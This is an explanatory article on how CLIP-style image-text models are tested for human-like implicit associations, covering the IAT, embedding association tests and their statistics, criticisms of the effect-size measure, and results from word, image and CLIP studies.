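# Human-like associations in CLIP-style models: whether they come from the training data, and how agreement with people is measured

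## What are CLIP-style models and human implicit associations?

A CLIP-style model is a machine-learning system that places pictures and text in a shared space, so that a program can compute how closely any picture matches any phrase. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Many organisations have since trained similar models, mostly on captioned images from the internet. In the shared space, flowers tend to lie closer to pleasant things than insects do, and some social groups lie closer to pleasant things than others. Psychologists find similar patterns in people with a timed sorting task, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 CLIP-style models and reported that about 79% of 3,406 test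 results matched the direction of the human associations.

### Training on captioned images

Before CLIP, developers usually trained image classifiers on pictures that people had labelled using a fixed list of categories. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on pictures with ordinary captions instead. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

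The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, each a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers. It is trained on batches of photos paired with captions. Suppose a batch holds photos of a rose, a wasp and a violin, each with its caption. The program computes a similarity score for each of the nine possible pairings of a photo with a caption. It then adjusts both encoders slightly so that the three real pairings score higher and the six false ones score lower, and moves on to the next batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion possible pairings at each step.

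The team chose its training method for efficiency. It had first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow because people write many different things beside similar pictures. Training a model only to match captions with pictures was about four times as efficient as even a simplified version of word prediction.

The only training signal is which image is paired with which text, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out. No label marks a rose as pleasant or a wasp as nasty, so if the trained model places roses nearer to pleasant words, that is a by-product of learning the pairings.

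The training method has changed little. *Clipstral* (2026) describes Mistral's model Clipstral, which uses the same objective with a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs and roughly 150,000 pairs per step. However, Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch, whereas Mistral started from an existing vision encoder and an existing text model. Some of the associations Clipstral encodes may therefore come from data outside its image-text pairs.

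### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder produces a list of numbers called an embedding. Each of Clipstral's embeddings has 1,024 numbers and works like an arrow from the centre of a space with 1,024 dimensions. The usual measure of how closely a model associates two things is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For arrows of length 1, it equals the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. For example, the two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

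A single value of this kind means little alone, because training rewards the model for scoring a real pair higher than the false pairs in its batch, not for reaching any particular level. Researchers therefore work with differences. For example, they test whether a photo of a rose lies nearer to "happy" than to "ugly", and whether the gap is wider than for a photo of a wasp. They can also compare two images or two texts, although the training objective scores only images against texts. In this setting, "association" means closeness in the space and does not imply that the model likes or believes anything.

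### What people use the models for in 2026

In zero-shot classification, a program sorts images into categories without training examples of those categories. It embeds a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a wasp", and picks the phrase whose embedding is nearest to the image's. Image search compares a phrase with every image in a collection in the same way. Both uses are current, and *Clipstral* tests its model on them against 13 other open models, including Google's SigLIP2 and Meta's MetaCLIP 2. It also tests the model on video search and the removal of near-duplicate images.

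Developers also use these models to choose training data for other models, so an older model's similarity scores help determine which captions a newer model learns from. A common filter, according to *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), keeps the pairs whose image and text have the highest cosine similarity under OpenAI's original CLIP. *InfCLIP* (2026) finds that most methods for valuing CLIP training data rely on that score.

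CLIP-style encoders have a more mixed record as components of other models. They became standard front ends for language models that accept images (*MS-Resampler*, 2026), and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model. But some designs, such as Chameleon and Emu3, feed image codes directly into the same stream as text (*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, 2026). *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that when developers add vision to a finished language model, a MetaCLIP encoder does worse than one trained from scratch for the purpose.

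Image generators have largely switched from CLIP-style text encoders to general language models. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace this change in *i1*, from early systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the most recent ones. A finding about associations in CLIP-style models therefore bears more directly on image search and classification than on the newest image generators.

### Valence and the Implicit Association Test

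Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. "Love" and "gentle" are pleasant words, while "poison" and "vomit" are unpleasant. Researchers usually measure valence by asking people for ratings. Ghate and colleagues took their words and pictures from collections that people had already rated.

Some people will not answer frankly when a psychologist asks how they feel about an ethnic group. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to get around this problem. Participants sort words or pictures into categories without being asked for an opinion. The items appear one at a time on a computer, and participants press one of two keys as fast as possible to sort each one. In the example from Project Implicit's *IAT Explanation* (2025), the targets are flowers (tulip, daisy) and insects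 (flea, wasp), and the attributes are pleasant words (cheer, happy) and unpleasant words (evil, gloomy).

The standard test has seven blocks. The table follows the layout in *DscoreApp* (Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto, 2020), with trial counts from *Same same, but different*, a study in which healthy young adults took the flower-insect test.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
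| 1 | 20 | Flowers | Insects |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | Flowers or pleasant | Insects or unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | Flowers or pleasant | Insects or unpleasant |
| 5 | 20 | Insects | Flowers |
| 6 | 20 | Insects or pleasant | Flowers or unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | Insects or pleasant | Flowers or unpleasant |

In blocks 1, 2 and 5, participants only learn the keys. The test compares response times in blocks 3 and 4, where flowers share a key with pleasant words, with those in blocks 6 and 7, where insects share a key with pleasant words. A participant who likes wasps must still press the insect key for "wasp", and many versions show a red cross after a wrong answer. Even so, most people respond more slowly when insects and pleasant words share a key. The order of the two conditions affects the result, so researchers commonly give half the participants the reverse order.

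The usual score, called *D*, expresses this slowing in standard units. Researchers subtract the average response time in block 3 from that in block 6, then divide by the standard deviation of all the trials in the two blocks together. They do the same with blocks 4 and 7, and *D* is the mean of the two results. For example, if someone averaged 850 milliseconds in the insect-pleasant blocks and 700 in the flower-pleasant blocks, with a standard deviation of 300 for each pair of blocks, *D* would be 0.5. With this order of subtraction, a positive score indicates a preference for flowers. Epifania and colleagues give Project Implicit's rough guide to size, in which 0.15 is slight, 0.35 moderate and 0.65 strong.

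In the original experiment, which predates this scoring rule, 32 students at the University of Washington were on average 167 milliseconds slower when insects rather than flowers shared a key with pleasant words. That difference is 1.19 times the standard deviation across participants, which is conventionally considered a large effect. The difference was slightly larger, 186 milliseconds, for musical instruments and weapons. When asked directly, the students also said they liked flowers far better than insects, so the direct and indirect measures agree in direction for these categories.

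### What the test measures is in dispute

Researchers infer associations from speed because people sort faster when the categories that share a key already go together for them. They disagree about what more the results show, and even about what "implicit" means. Some psychologists take it to mean automatic or unconscious. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, prefer the narrower sense of "indirectly measured", and say only that the test "presumably" measures the strength of associations. Hahn and colleagues found that people can predict their own IAT results quite accurately, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test reveals unconscious attitudes. Other researchers attribute part of the slowing to the sorting task itself. Rothermund and Wentura, for instance, propose that participants simplify the task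 by grouping the more conspicuous categories, which include unpleasant things. Familiarity can also distort the results, because a category that participants barely know will appear disliked.

Researchers also disagree about what a score of zero means. It indicates equal speed in both conditions, which is usually read as no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that on the race test the true point of no preference is about half a standard deviation above zero, so the test overstates by some 30% the share of people with an implicit preference for White people. Greenwald and his co-authors reply with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents, in which a prediction that should hold only if zero means "no difference" held almost exactly. Greenwald helped to devise the test, and the reply depends on a particular theory of how associations fit together, so a sceptic could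 reasonably remain unconvinced. The disagreement matters for comparisons with a model because these often use only the direction of the human result. A shift of half a standard deviation could erase a small preference, but it would be very unlikely to reverse one as large as the preference for flowers.

When the same people take an IAT twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.50 on average. Greenwald and colleagues consider that too low for judging an individual from one sitting but adequate for comparing groups. Researchers compare models with group averages, so reliability is less of an obstacle here. A later section covers the separate question of whether IAT scores predict behavior.

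### Flowers as a calibration check

Flowers, insects, instruments and weapons are non-social categories, while groups of people defined by race, gender or age are social categories. Researchers run the same test on both, but for different reasons.

The 1998 experiments began with flowers and insects because the researchers expected nearly everyone to prefer flowers. They remarked that, perhaps for this reason, people do not usually regard such contrasts as matters of attitude. The flower test is therefore a check on the procedure. A preference for flowers shows that the procedure can detect a strong and widely shared difference in valence. If no preference appears, the procedure or the choice of words is probably at fault. Ghate and colleagues use flowers and instruments as baselines alongside their tests of race, gender and age.

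Such a result doesn't measure prejudice. Nobody is wronged when a model places wasps near unpleasant words, and a model that failed to do so might be a poor guide to how people write about wasps. Success with flowers also doesn't guarantee that a test on social groups works equally well, because photographs of people differ in expression, clothing and setting as well as in the group they are meant to represent.

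For social categories, there may also be no single human answer for a model to match. In their second experiment, Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz gave 16 Korean American and 15 Japanese American students a test that paired Korean and Japanese surnames with pleasant and unpleasant words. On average, each group favoured its own ethnicity by almost the same amount, so a model that agreed with one group would have disagreed with the other.

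### From people to data to model to harm

The claim that CLIP-style models learn human bias from their data and pass it on combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Captioned images are at best an imperfect reflection of what people think and feel. Some people post far more than others, and people write captions for particular purposes. Developers then select which image-caption pairs to use. For example, OpenAI's cap of 20,000 pairs per query changed the balance of subjects before training began.

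Patterns in the captioned images a model is trained on may produce the associations in its embeddings. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines bias in the data and bias in the model separately. Bias in the data is, for instance, the difference between how often an occupation occurs with people perceived as men and how often it occurs with people perceived as women. Bias in the model is the same difference computed from the model's predictions. Both measurements are needed to check whether changing the data changes the model.

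Whether a model's associations cause harm depends on how someone uses its embeddings. A photo library that ranked one group's portraits lower in a search for "a friendly face" would put that group at a disadvantage, but the same association might make no difference to a program that removes duplicates. After training more than 150 models, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that balancing the data reduces bias in the model but is not enough for fair behaviour in later use.

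Agreement between a model's associations and people's IAT results does not show where the model's associations came from, because the comparison leaves out the training data. The agreement is consistent with captions carrying human attitudes into the embeddings, but it would also arise if people's attitudes and the captions both reflected the same facts, such as that wasps sting.

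## How is an association in an embedding measured?

Researchers usually measure associations in a model with an embedding association test (EAT). *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the first one, a counterpart of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for word vectors. The test keeps the IAT's two sets of targets and two sets of attributes but replaces response times with cosine similarities. The result is an effect size, d, whose sign gives the direction of the association.

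### From cosines to an effect size

The calculation starts with a single target, w. Its score is its mean cosine with the first set of attributes, A, minus its mean cosine with the second set, B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If a photo of a rose has a mean cosine of 0.25 with the pleasant words and 0.21 with the unpleasant words, its score is 0.04. Once every target has a score, the program takes the mean score of the first target set, X, subtracts the mean score of the second, Y, and divides by the standard deviation of all the targets' scores together:

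d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y

Swapping X and Y reverses the sign of d, so the sign is meaningful only once the researcher has fixed their order. Ghate and colleagues order their sets so that a positive d always indicates the direction they expect from people.

In an example with four photos, the rose scores 0.04, the daisy 0.02, the butterfly 0.01 and the wasp −0.01. The flowers average 0.03 and the insects 0, a difference of 0.03. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.0208, so d is 0.03 / 0.0208, or about 1.44.

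This is the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three rather than four. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this version and reports that Caliskan and colleagues did too. Dividing by four would give a d of 1.66. The choice matters with a handful of targets, though hardly with dozens, and the published formulas often don't specify which version they use.

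If every score is divided by ten, the difference shrinks to 0.003 and the standard deviation to 0.00208, but d is still 1.44. So d measures how far apart the two sets are relative to the spread of the scores, not the absolute gap in similarity. Adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change d either, although all four photos, including the wasp, would then be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. A positive d therefore means that flowers are more pleasant than insects in the embedding, but not necessarily that insects are unpleasant.

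### The permutation test

Four arbitrary photos will almost always produce some difference, so Caliskan and colleagues paired d with a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that the labels "flower" and "insect" have nothing to do with the scores. The program keeps the scores fixed, relabels the targets in every possible way that leaves the two sets equal in size, and counts how often the relabelled difference is at least as large as the real one. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. In the example there are six ways to split the photos:

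| Scores labelled "flower" | Scores labelled "insect" | Difference of sums | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.02 (the real labels) | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| 0.04, 0.01 | 0.02, −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.04, −0.01 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04, −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02, −0.01 | 0.04, 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.96 |
| 0.01, −0.01 | 0.04, 0.02 | −0.06 | −1.44 |

Only the real labelling reaches 0.06, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the smallest p-value possible with two items in each set, however well the sets separate. Four items in each set allow 70 splits and a minimum p-value of about 0.014, and eight allow 12,870 splits and a minimum below 0.0001.

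The table also shows that small sets can easily produce large effects. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, and four of the six labellings give a d above 0.8 or below −0.8. Across all relabellings, the standard deviation of d is √(2/m), where m is the number of items on each side. This is 1 for two items, 0.5 for eight and 0.24 for 35, so a d of 0.2 may be due to chance alone even in a fairly large test.

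Programs carry out the test differently. Caliskan and colleagues defined the p-value as the share of splits with a strictly larger difference than the real one, but May and colleagues report that Caliskan's team calculated it by drawing 100,000 random splits, fitting a normal curve to the results and reading the p-value off its tail. May and colleagues found that their own data didn't always follow a normal curve. Their program lists every split if there are at most 100,000 and otherwise samples 99,999, and it counts ties as well as larger differences. It adds one to the count when it samples, so it can't report a p-value below 0.00001.

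The p-value accounts only for chance in which targets carry which label. It takes the attribute words as given and treats each target's score as exact, although the score is an average of cosines that may vary a good deal. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to treating these averages as single observations. Using simulated data that contained no bias of the intended kind, they obtained results similar to published ones and concluded that the standard procedure creates false confidence. They propose a hierarchical Bayesian model instead, which estimates the associations at several levels of detail and keeps the uncertainty at each.

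### Human and model effect sizes

For sets of equal size, d always lies between −2 and 2. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the version whose standard deviation divides by the full number of targets. The limit exists because the standard deviation is taken across both sets together, so it grows with the gap between them as well as the spread within them. If every flower scores 1 and every insect 0, the gap is 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and d is 2. Doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation, so d is still 2. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is slightly lower, at 1.73 for four targets and 1.94 for sixteen.

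Cohen's d, psychologists' usual effect size for comparing two groups, has no such ceiling because it divides by the spread within the groups only. For the four photos it would be 2.12 instead of 1.44. Researchers who describe an EAT result as small (0.2), medium (0.5) or large (0.8) are using conventional labels that were made for Cohen's d.

The comparison with people is even looser, because the IAT's effect size is relative to the spread across participants, whereas in an EAT the "subjects", as Caliskan and colleagues put it, are words. One of their tests compared men's and women's names on career and family words. The published human effect was 0.72 and theirs was 1.81. With eight names a side, 1.81 is close to the ceiling, so the two sets of names hardly overlap in their associations. A human effect of 0.72 means that the average slowing was somewhat smaller than the typical difference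 between one person and another. The ratio of the two numbers therefore doesn't show how much more biased the embedding is than the participants. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, print the two kinds of effect size side by side and warn that readers can compare their signs but not their magnitudes. The sign of d depends only on its numerator, since the standard deviation is always positive.

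### From words to sentences and images

Researchers have used almost the same formulas since 2016 but have changed the inputs. Caliskan and colleagues called their version the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They took their word lists directly from earlier IAT studies and ran the test on GloVe, a ready-made set of vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text. GloVe had exactly one vector for each of its 2.2 million words.

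Later language models compute a vector for a whole sentence. To test these models, May and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word into plain templates such as "This is Katie" or "Katie is here". The templates should add almost no meaning. In an experiment on gender bias, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared nine such templates and found that their results correlated very weakly, and in some cases negatively. Wording also matters when a test of a CLIP-style model uses text, because a bare word and a sentence about it may give different results.

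Templates also turn one name into half a dozen or more sentences. The permutation test shuffles these as if they were separate observations, although "This is Katie" and "That is Katie" are nearly the same. May and colleagues found that their sentence tests tended to give more significant results than the word tests but smaller effects. The larger number of items would produce that pattern even if the sentences added no real information.

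May and colleagues had another reason for caution, because two similar tests gave inconsistent results. One paired men and women with mathematics and art, and the other paired them with science and art, so the two should have agreed. For the language model BERT, the p-values on the sentence versions were 0.00001 for the mathematics test and 0.14 for the science test. For an early GPT model they were 0.89 and 0.0001, so the order was reversed. May and colleagues suspected that the words in a set didn't form a coherent category for these models, or that cosine similarity was the wrong measure for them. The concern about cosine similarity is weaker for CLIP-style models when a test compares images with text, since training directly adjusts those cosines. It still applies when a test compares text with text or images with images.

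Steed and Caliskan adapted the method to images with the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which they applied to two models trained on images without labels or captions. They kept the same formulas, but abstract attributes were hard to depict. An image search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself, so they searched instead for concrete things that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant, such as a sunset or a morgue. They collected about five pictures for each search term, in case one was odd, and preferred plain backgrounds. For some social groups they kept the pictures from the original IATs, which left as few as four images per group, too few for any p-value as low as 0.01.

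Steed and Caliskan checked how often the image test finds an association where there is none by shuffling all the images of the flower-insect test, targets and attributes alike, into 1,000 random arrangements. About 10.3% of these were significant at the 0.1 level and 1.2% at the 0.01 level, close to the 10% and 1% expected by chance. The arithmetic of the test is therefore sound, but a significant result can still come from something other than a learned association. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) applied the iEAT to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some categories still gave significant results. The paper describes the findings on combinations of race and gender as likely false positives. Another possibility is that the sets of pictures differed in colour or background, which even an untrained network can pass on to its embeddings. Random shuffling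 wouldn't reveal this, because it mixes the sets together.

CLIP-style models place images and text in a shared space, which made it possible to run mixed tests with images on one side and text on the other. Ghate and colleagues use all four combinations, for a total of 26 tests per model: five with images on both sides, eight with text on both sides, five with image targets and text attributes, and eight with text targets and image attributes. More tests have text targets because these represent groups of people in two ways, by first names and by words for the group.

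### Scoring one item at a time

The single-category version, SC-EAT, has one target and no comparison group:

es(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

The numerator is the score s(w, A, B). The denominator is the spread of one target's cosines across the attributes, whereas the full test uses the spread of scores across the targets. Suppose a photo has cosines of 0.26 and 0.24 with two pleasant words and 0.23 and 0.21 with two unpleasant ones. The difference in means is 0.03 and the result is 1.44. A second photo, with cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 with the pleasant words and 0.27 and 0.17 with the unpleasant ones, has the same difference in means but a result of only 0.50, because its cosines vary more from word to word.

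The formula comes from Caliskan and colleagues, who used it to check whether the vectors of occupation names reflected the share of women in each occupation. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, use it to score photos of faces. They compare each photo with the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative words from a list that people had rated, with each word placed in a neutral sentence. An ordinary EAT gives one number for two whole groups, but this method gives one for each photo, which they can compare with what the model retrieves for that photo.

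The drawback of the SC-EAT is that its zero point is less reliable. If the chosen pleasant words happen to lie nearer than the unpleasant ones to photographs in general, every face will get a positive score, and so will photos of unrelated things such as car parks. In the full test, this shift affects both target sets equally and cancels out.

### Formal criticisms of the statistic

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their first proof concerns GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling, in which the inner product of two words' vectors reflects how often the words occur together. The inner product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors. The cosine therefore leaves out length, which varies with how common a word is. Suppose a word with a vector of length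 1 has an inner product of 0.3 with both a pleasant and an unpleasant word, so it is neutral between them in the training data. If the pleasant word's vector has length 1 and the unpleasant word's has length 1.5 because the words differ in frequency, the cosines are 0.3 and 0.2, and the neutral word appears to lean towards the pleasant one. The problem is small for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that pleasant and unpleasant words are equally common.

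The proof doesn't carry over directly to CLIP-style models, because their training objective matches images with captions by cosine, which ignores vector length. Common and rare words might still differ in other ways, but that would need separate evidence. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) also defends the cosine on practical grounds, because many applications rank items by cosine similarity and so any bias in the cosines is present in the scores they use. The same is true of image search and zero-shot classification with CLIP-style models.

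The second proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues concerns tests with a single target on each side. The standard deviation is then always half the gap, so d is either 2 or −2, no matter how small the gap is. They show that this is easy to exploit. With "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes, "door" comes out as more male than "curtain", and with "woman" and "man" it comes out as more female. Both results have the maximum effect size and a p-value of 0.0, but that p-value depends on the strict inequality in the original definition. There are only two ways to label two words, so under May and colleagues' rule, which counts ties, the p-value would be 0.5. The example is a good reason to distrust d in very small tests, but it doesn't show that a careful permutation test fails.

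As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, which is the inner product of a word's vector with the main direction in which pairs such as "man" and "woman" differ. This suits gender, which has natural word pairs, but it is less obvious how to pair pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

Schröder and colleagues raise a different objection, that d can miss bias. They set two requirements for a bias score. Its extreme values should not depend on how a particular model embeds the attributes, and it should indicate "no bias" only if every target is neutral. The item score s(w, A, B) meets only the second requirement, because its largest possible value is the distance between the averages of the two attribute sets (taken after scaling every vector to length 1), which differs from model to model. The effect size d meets the first requirement but can be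 0 when targets are biased. For example, if each target set has two occupations, one scoring 0.05 and the other −0.05, all four are biased and d is 0. If all the targets have the same score, as in a perfectly neutral model, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

The second requirement is stricter than what the EAT was designed to meet. Caliskan and colleagues wanted to know whether two sets differ on average, and for that purpose zero is the right answer in the first case. The problem arises when researchers use d as a general measure of how biased a model is. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) traces how researchers went from using the measure to show that the IAT could be replicated in word vectors to using it to predict bias, and describes the reasoning behind this change as "somewhat muddy".

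d can be misleading even as a measure of the difference between two sets. Schröder and colleagues illustrate this with occupations in BERT. Comparing footballer and bishop with hairdresser and sociologist gave a d of 1.73. When they replaced bishop with lawmaker and sociologist with nurse, which they describe as more strongly stereotyped, d fell to almost zero. The second result doesn't fit that description, because d is at least 1 whenever both words in one pair score higher than both words in the other. Either one of the new words lay on the unexpected side or the calculation was wrong.

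The underlying point is still correct, as the four photos show. If the rose's score rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the others stay the same, the gap between flowers and insects grows from 0.03 to 0.08, but d falls from 1.44 to 1.18 because the flowers now differ more among themselves. So a model with a higher d doesn't necessarily have a larger gap. This affects any study that compares the size of d across models, as Ghate and colleagues do when they relate it to training data and performance. It affects their count of matching directions much less, because raising the rose's score doesn't change the sign of d.

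Schröder and colleagues propose a measure called SAME, which divides each item score by the distance between the averages of the attribute sets, so that the result stays between −1 and 1 in every model. It then averages the absolute values so that opposite biases can't cancel. This also removes the direction of the biases, so the main score can't show whether a model agrees with people. A companion measure of skew keeps the sign, but it describes one set of targets at a time, so it doesn't measure the contrast between two.

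## Do CLIP-style models reproduce human associations?

CLIP-style models consistently reproduce people's preference for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons. Their associations with race, gender and age point in the same direction as people's less often, and vary more between models and between versions of a test. Most of the evidence comes from Ghate and colleagues, who ran 26 embedding association tests (EATs) on each of 131 models. Earlier studies found similar associations in word vectors and in models trained only on images.

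### Word vectors

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on the GloVe word vectors, and all ten gave significant results in the expected direction, with effect sizes between 1.06 and 1.81. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were (1.50), as were instruments compared with weapons (1.53), European American names compared with African American names (1.41), and young people's names compared with old people's (1.21). Four more tests copied Implicit Association Tests (IATs) on stereotypes. In three, men were associated with careers, mathematics or science, and women with family or the arts. In the fourth, mental illness was associated with being temporary and physical illness with being permanent.

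The other two tests used names from a hiring experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the applicant's name, in response to 1,300 job advertisements. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In GloVe, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two word lists.

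Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every IAT result they tried, but they had picked IATs that came with word lists and measured attitudes widespread in society. They also dropped African American names that were too rare in the corpus, along with an equal number of European American names, which left 32 in each group. In an early draft of the same paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) repeated the tests using word2vec vectors trained on Google News instead of GloVe vectors and again found large, significant effects throughout.

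### Image models trained without captions

A model can acquire some of these associations without any text. Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained without labels on ImageNet's 1.2 million web images. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel in images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and SimCLRv2 learned to match altered copies of the same image, such as a cropped one and a blurred one. The table shows the results of all 15 tests next to the human effect sizes, most of which come from Project Implicit's website. A star marks a p-value below 0.1, the loosest level that Steed and Caliskan counted as significant.

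| Test | Images per group | People | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, valence | 35 | 1.35 | 0.34* | 1.69* |
| Men and women, career and family | 40 | 1.10 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men and women, science and liberal arts | 40 | 0.93 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| Arab Muslims and others, valence | 10 | 0.33 | 0.86* | 1.06* |
| White and Black people, tools and weapons | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86* | 1.38* |
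| The same with modern tools and weapons | 6 | – | 0.88* | 1.28* |
| Thin and fat people, valence | 10 | 1.83 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| Light and dark skin, valence | 7 | 0.73 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| Young and old people, valence | 6 | 1.23 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| European and African Americans, valence | 6 | 0.86 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| European and Asian Americans, American and foreign | 6 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| European and Native Americans, US and world | 8 | 0.46 | −0.33 | −0.19 |
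| Christianity and Judaism, valence | 7 | −0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Disability, valence | 4 | 1.05 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Sexuality, valence | 9 | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Eight tests gave a significant result in the expected direction in at least one of the two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2. Chance would account for about three at most, since each test was run on both models with a significance threshold of 0.1. Only five tests passed in both models, and two of those are versions of the same weapons test. The other three passed only in iGPT, and their effects in SimCLRv2 were negative.

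Steed and Caliskan suggest that the remaining seven tests failed because they had too few images. All seven had fewer than ten per group. With six per group, chance alone gives d a standard deviation of about 0.58, so a test could easily miss a moderate association. But the weapons tests passed with six images per group and the skin-tone test with seven, so a small set doesn't always prevent a clear result.

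The race test did not reproduce the human association in either model, and d was negative in both. Steed and Caliskan also tested iGPT on a new set of 40 photos per group, found through image searches and balanced between men and women. In this set, White people were closer to the pleasant pictures (d = 1.16). The model and the pleasant and unpleasant pictures stayed the same, so the change from −0.62 to 1.16 came from the portraits. With six portraits per group, the first figure is also well within the range of chance, so it is not evidence that iGPT favoured African Americans.

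Another problem is that iGPT's input pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they show little more than patches of colour. Lighter faces might have resembled the pleasant pictures because both were bright, rather than because the model had learned anything about how photographers portray people. Plain backgrounds don't solve this, because the faces in a skin-tone test themselves differ in brightness.

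### The first studies of CLIP

CLIP combined images and text, and several teams soon looked for social associations in it. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, found that CLIP and two related models linked being American with being White. They report that one of the related models, BLIP, which can answer questions about pictures, identified 97% of the White people in a set of portraits as American, but only 3% of the Asian people.

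*MultiModal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) looked beyond race and gender, ranking words by how close they lay to pictures of various groups in CLIP's embedding space. According to Ghate and colleagues' summary, images representing homosexuality lay near words such as "vulgar", while images representing heterosexuality lay near words such as "blissful". Pictures of different religions also formed clearly separate clusters.

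Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP to search a collection of portraits. They compiled 374 words in ten categories of possible bias, put each word into a prompt and examined which faces CLIP retrieved. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men.

These findings resemble familiar stereotypes, but the retrieval studies did not measure people's associations with the same faces and words. Their results therefore show that CLIP has a particular association, but not how closely it matches people's. Most of the studies also covered only a few models. According to Ghate and colleagues, earlier work on race had examined three CLIP models, and earlier work on gender had examined nine.

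The associations found in CLIP can depend on whether its image or text embeddings are tested. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) applied six tests to the text embeddings and six to the image embeddings. The significant associations in the image embeddings linked gender with career, while those in the text embeddings mainly linked gender with science or involved race. A single test could therefore mislead even about one model.

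### 131 models and 26 tests

Ghate and colleagues tested many more models, including nearly every openly available CLIP-style model they could find. Nine came from OpenAI. Another 29 came from Cherti and colleagues, who had trained models on different amounts of data from LAION, an open collection of web images with captions. The remaining 93 came from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that distributes such models. The models range from 102 million to 5 billion parameters and cover 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. Ghate and colleagues removed duplicates, including any OpenCLIP model with the same effect sizes as one of Cherti's. They took their measurements in August 2024, so the results don't cover newer models such as SigLIP2, MetaCLIP 2 or Clipstral.

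All 26 tests measure valence. They compare flowers with insects, instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old people. The first in each pair is expected to be more pleasant. The pictures and words for these targets came mainly from Steed and Caliskan and from May and colleagues. Ghate and colleagues collected new pictures of instruments, which the earlier image study had not included, and added the comparison of women with men.

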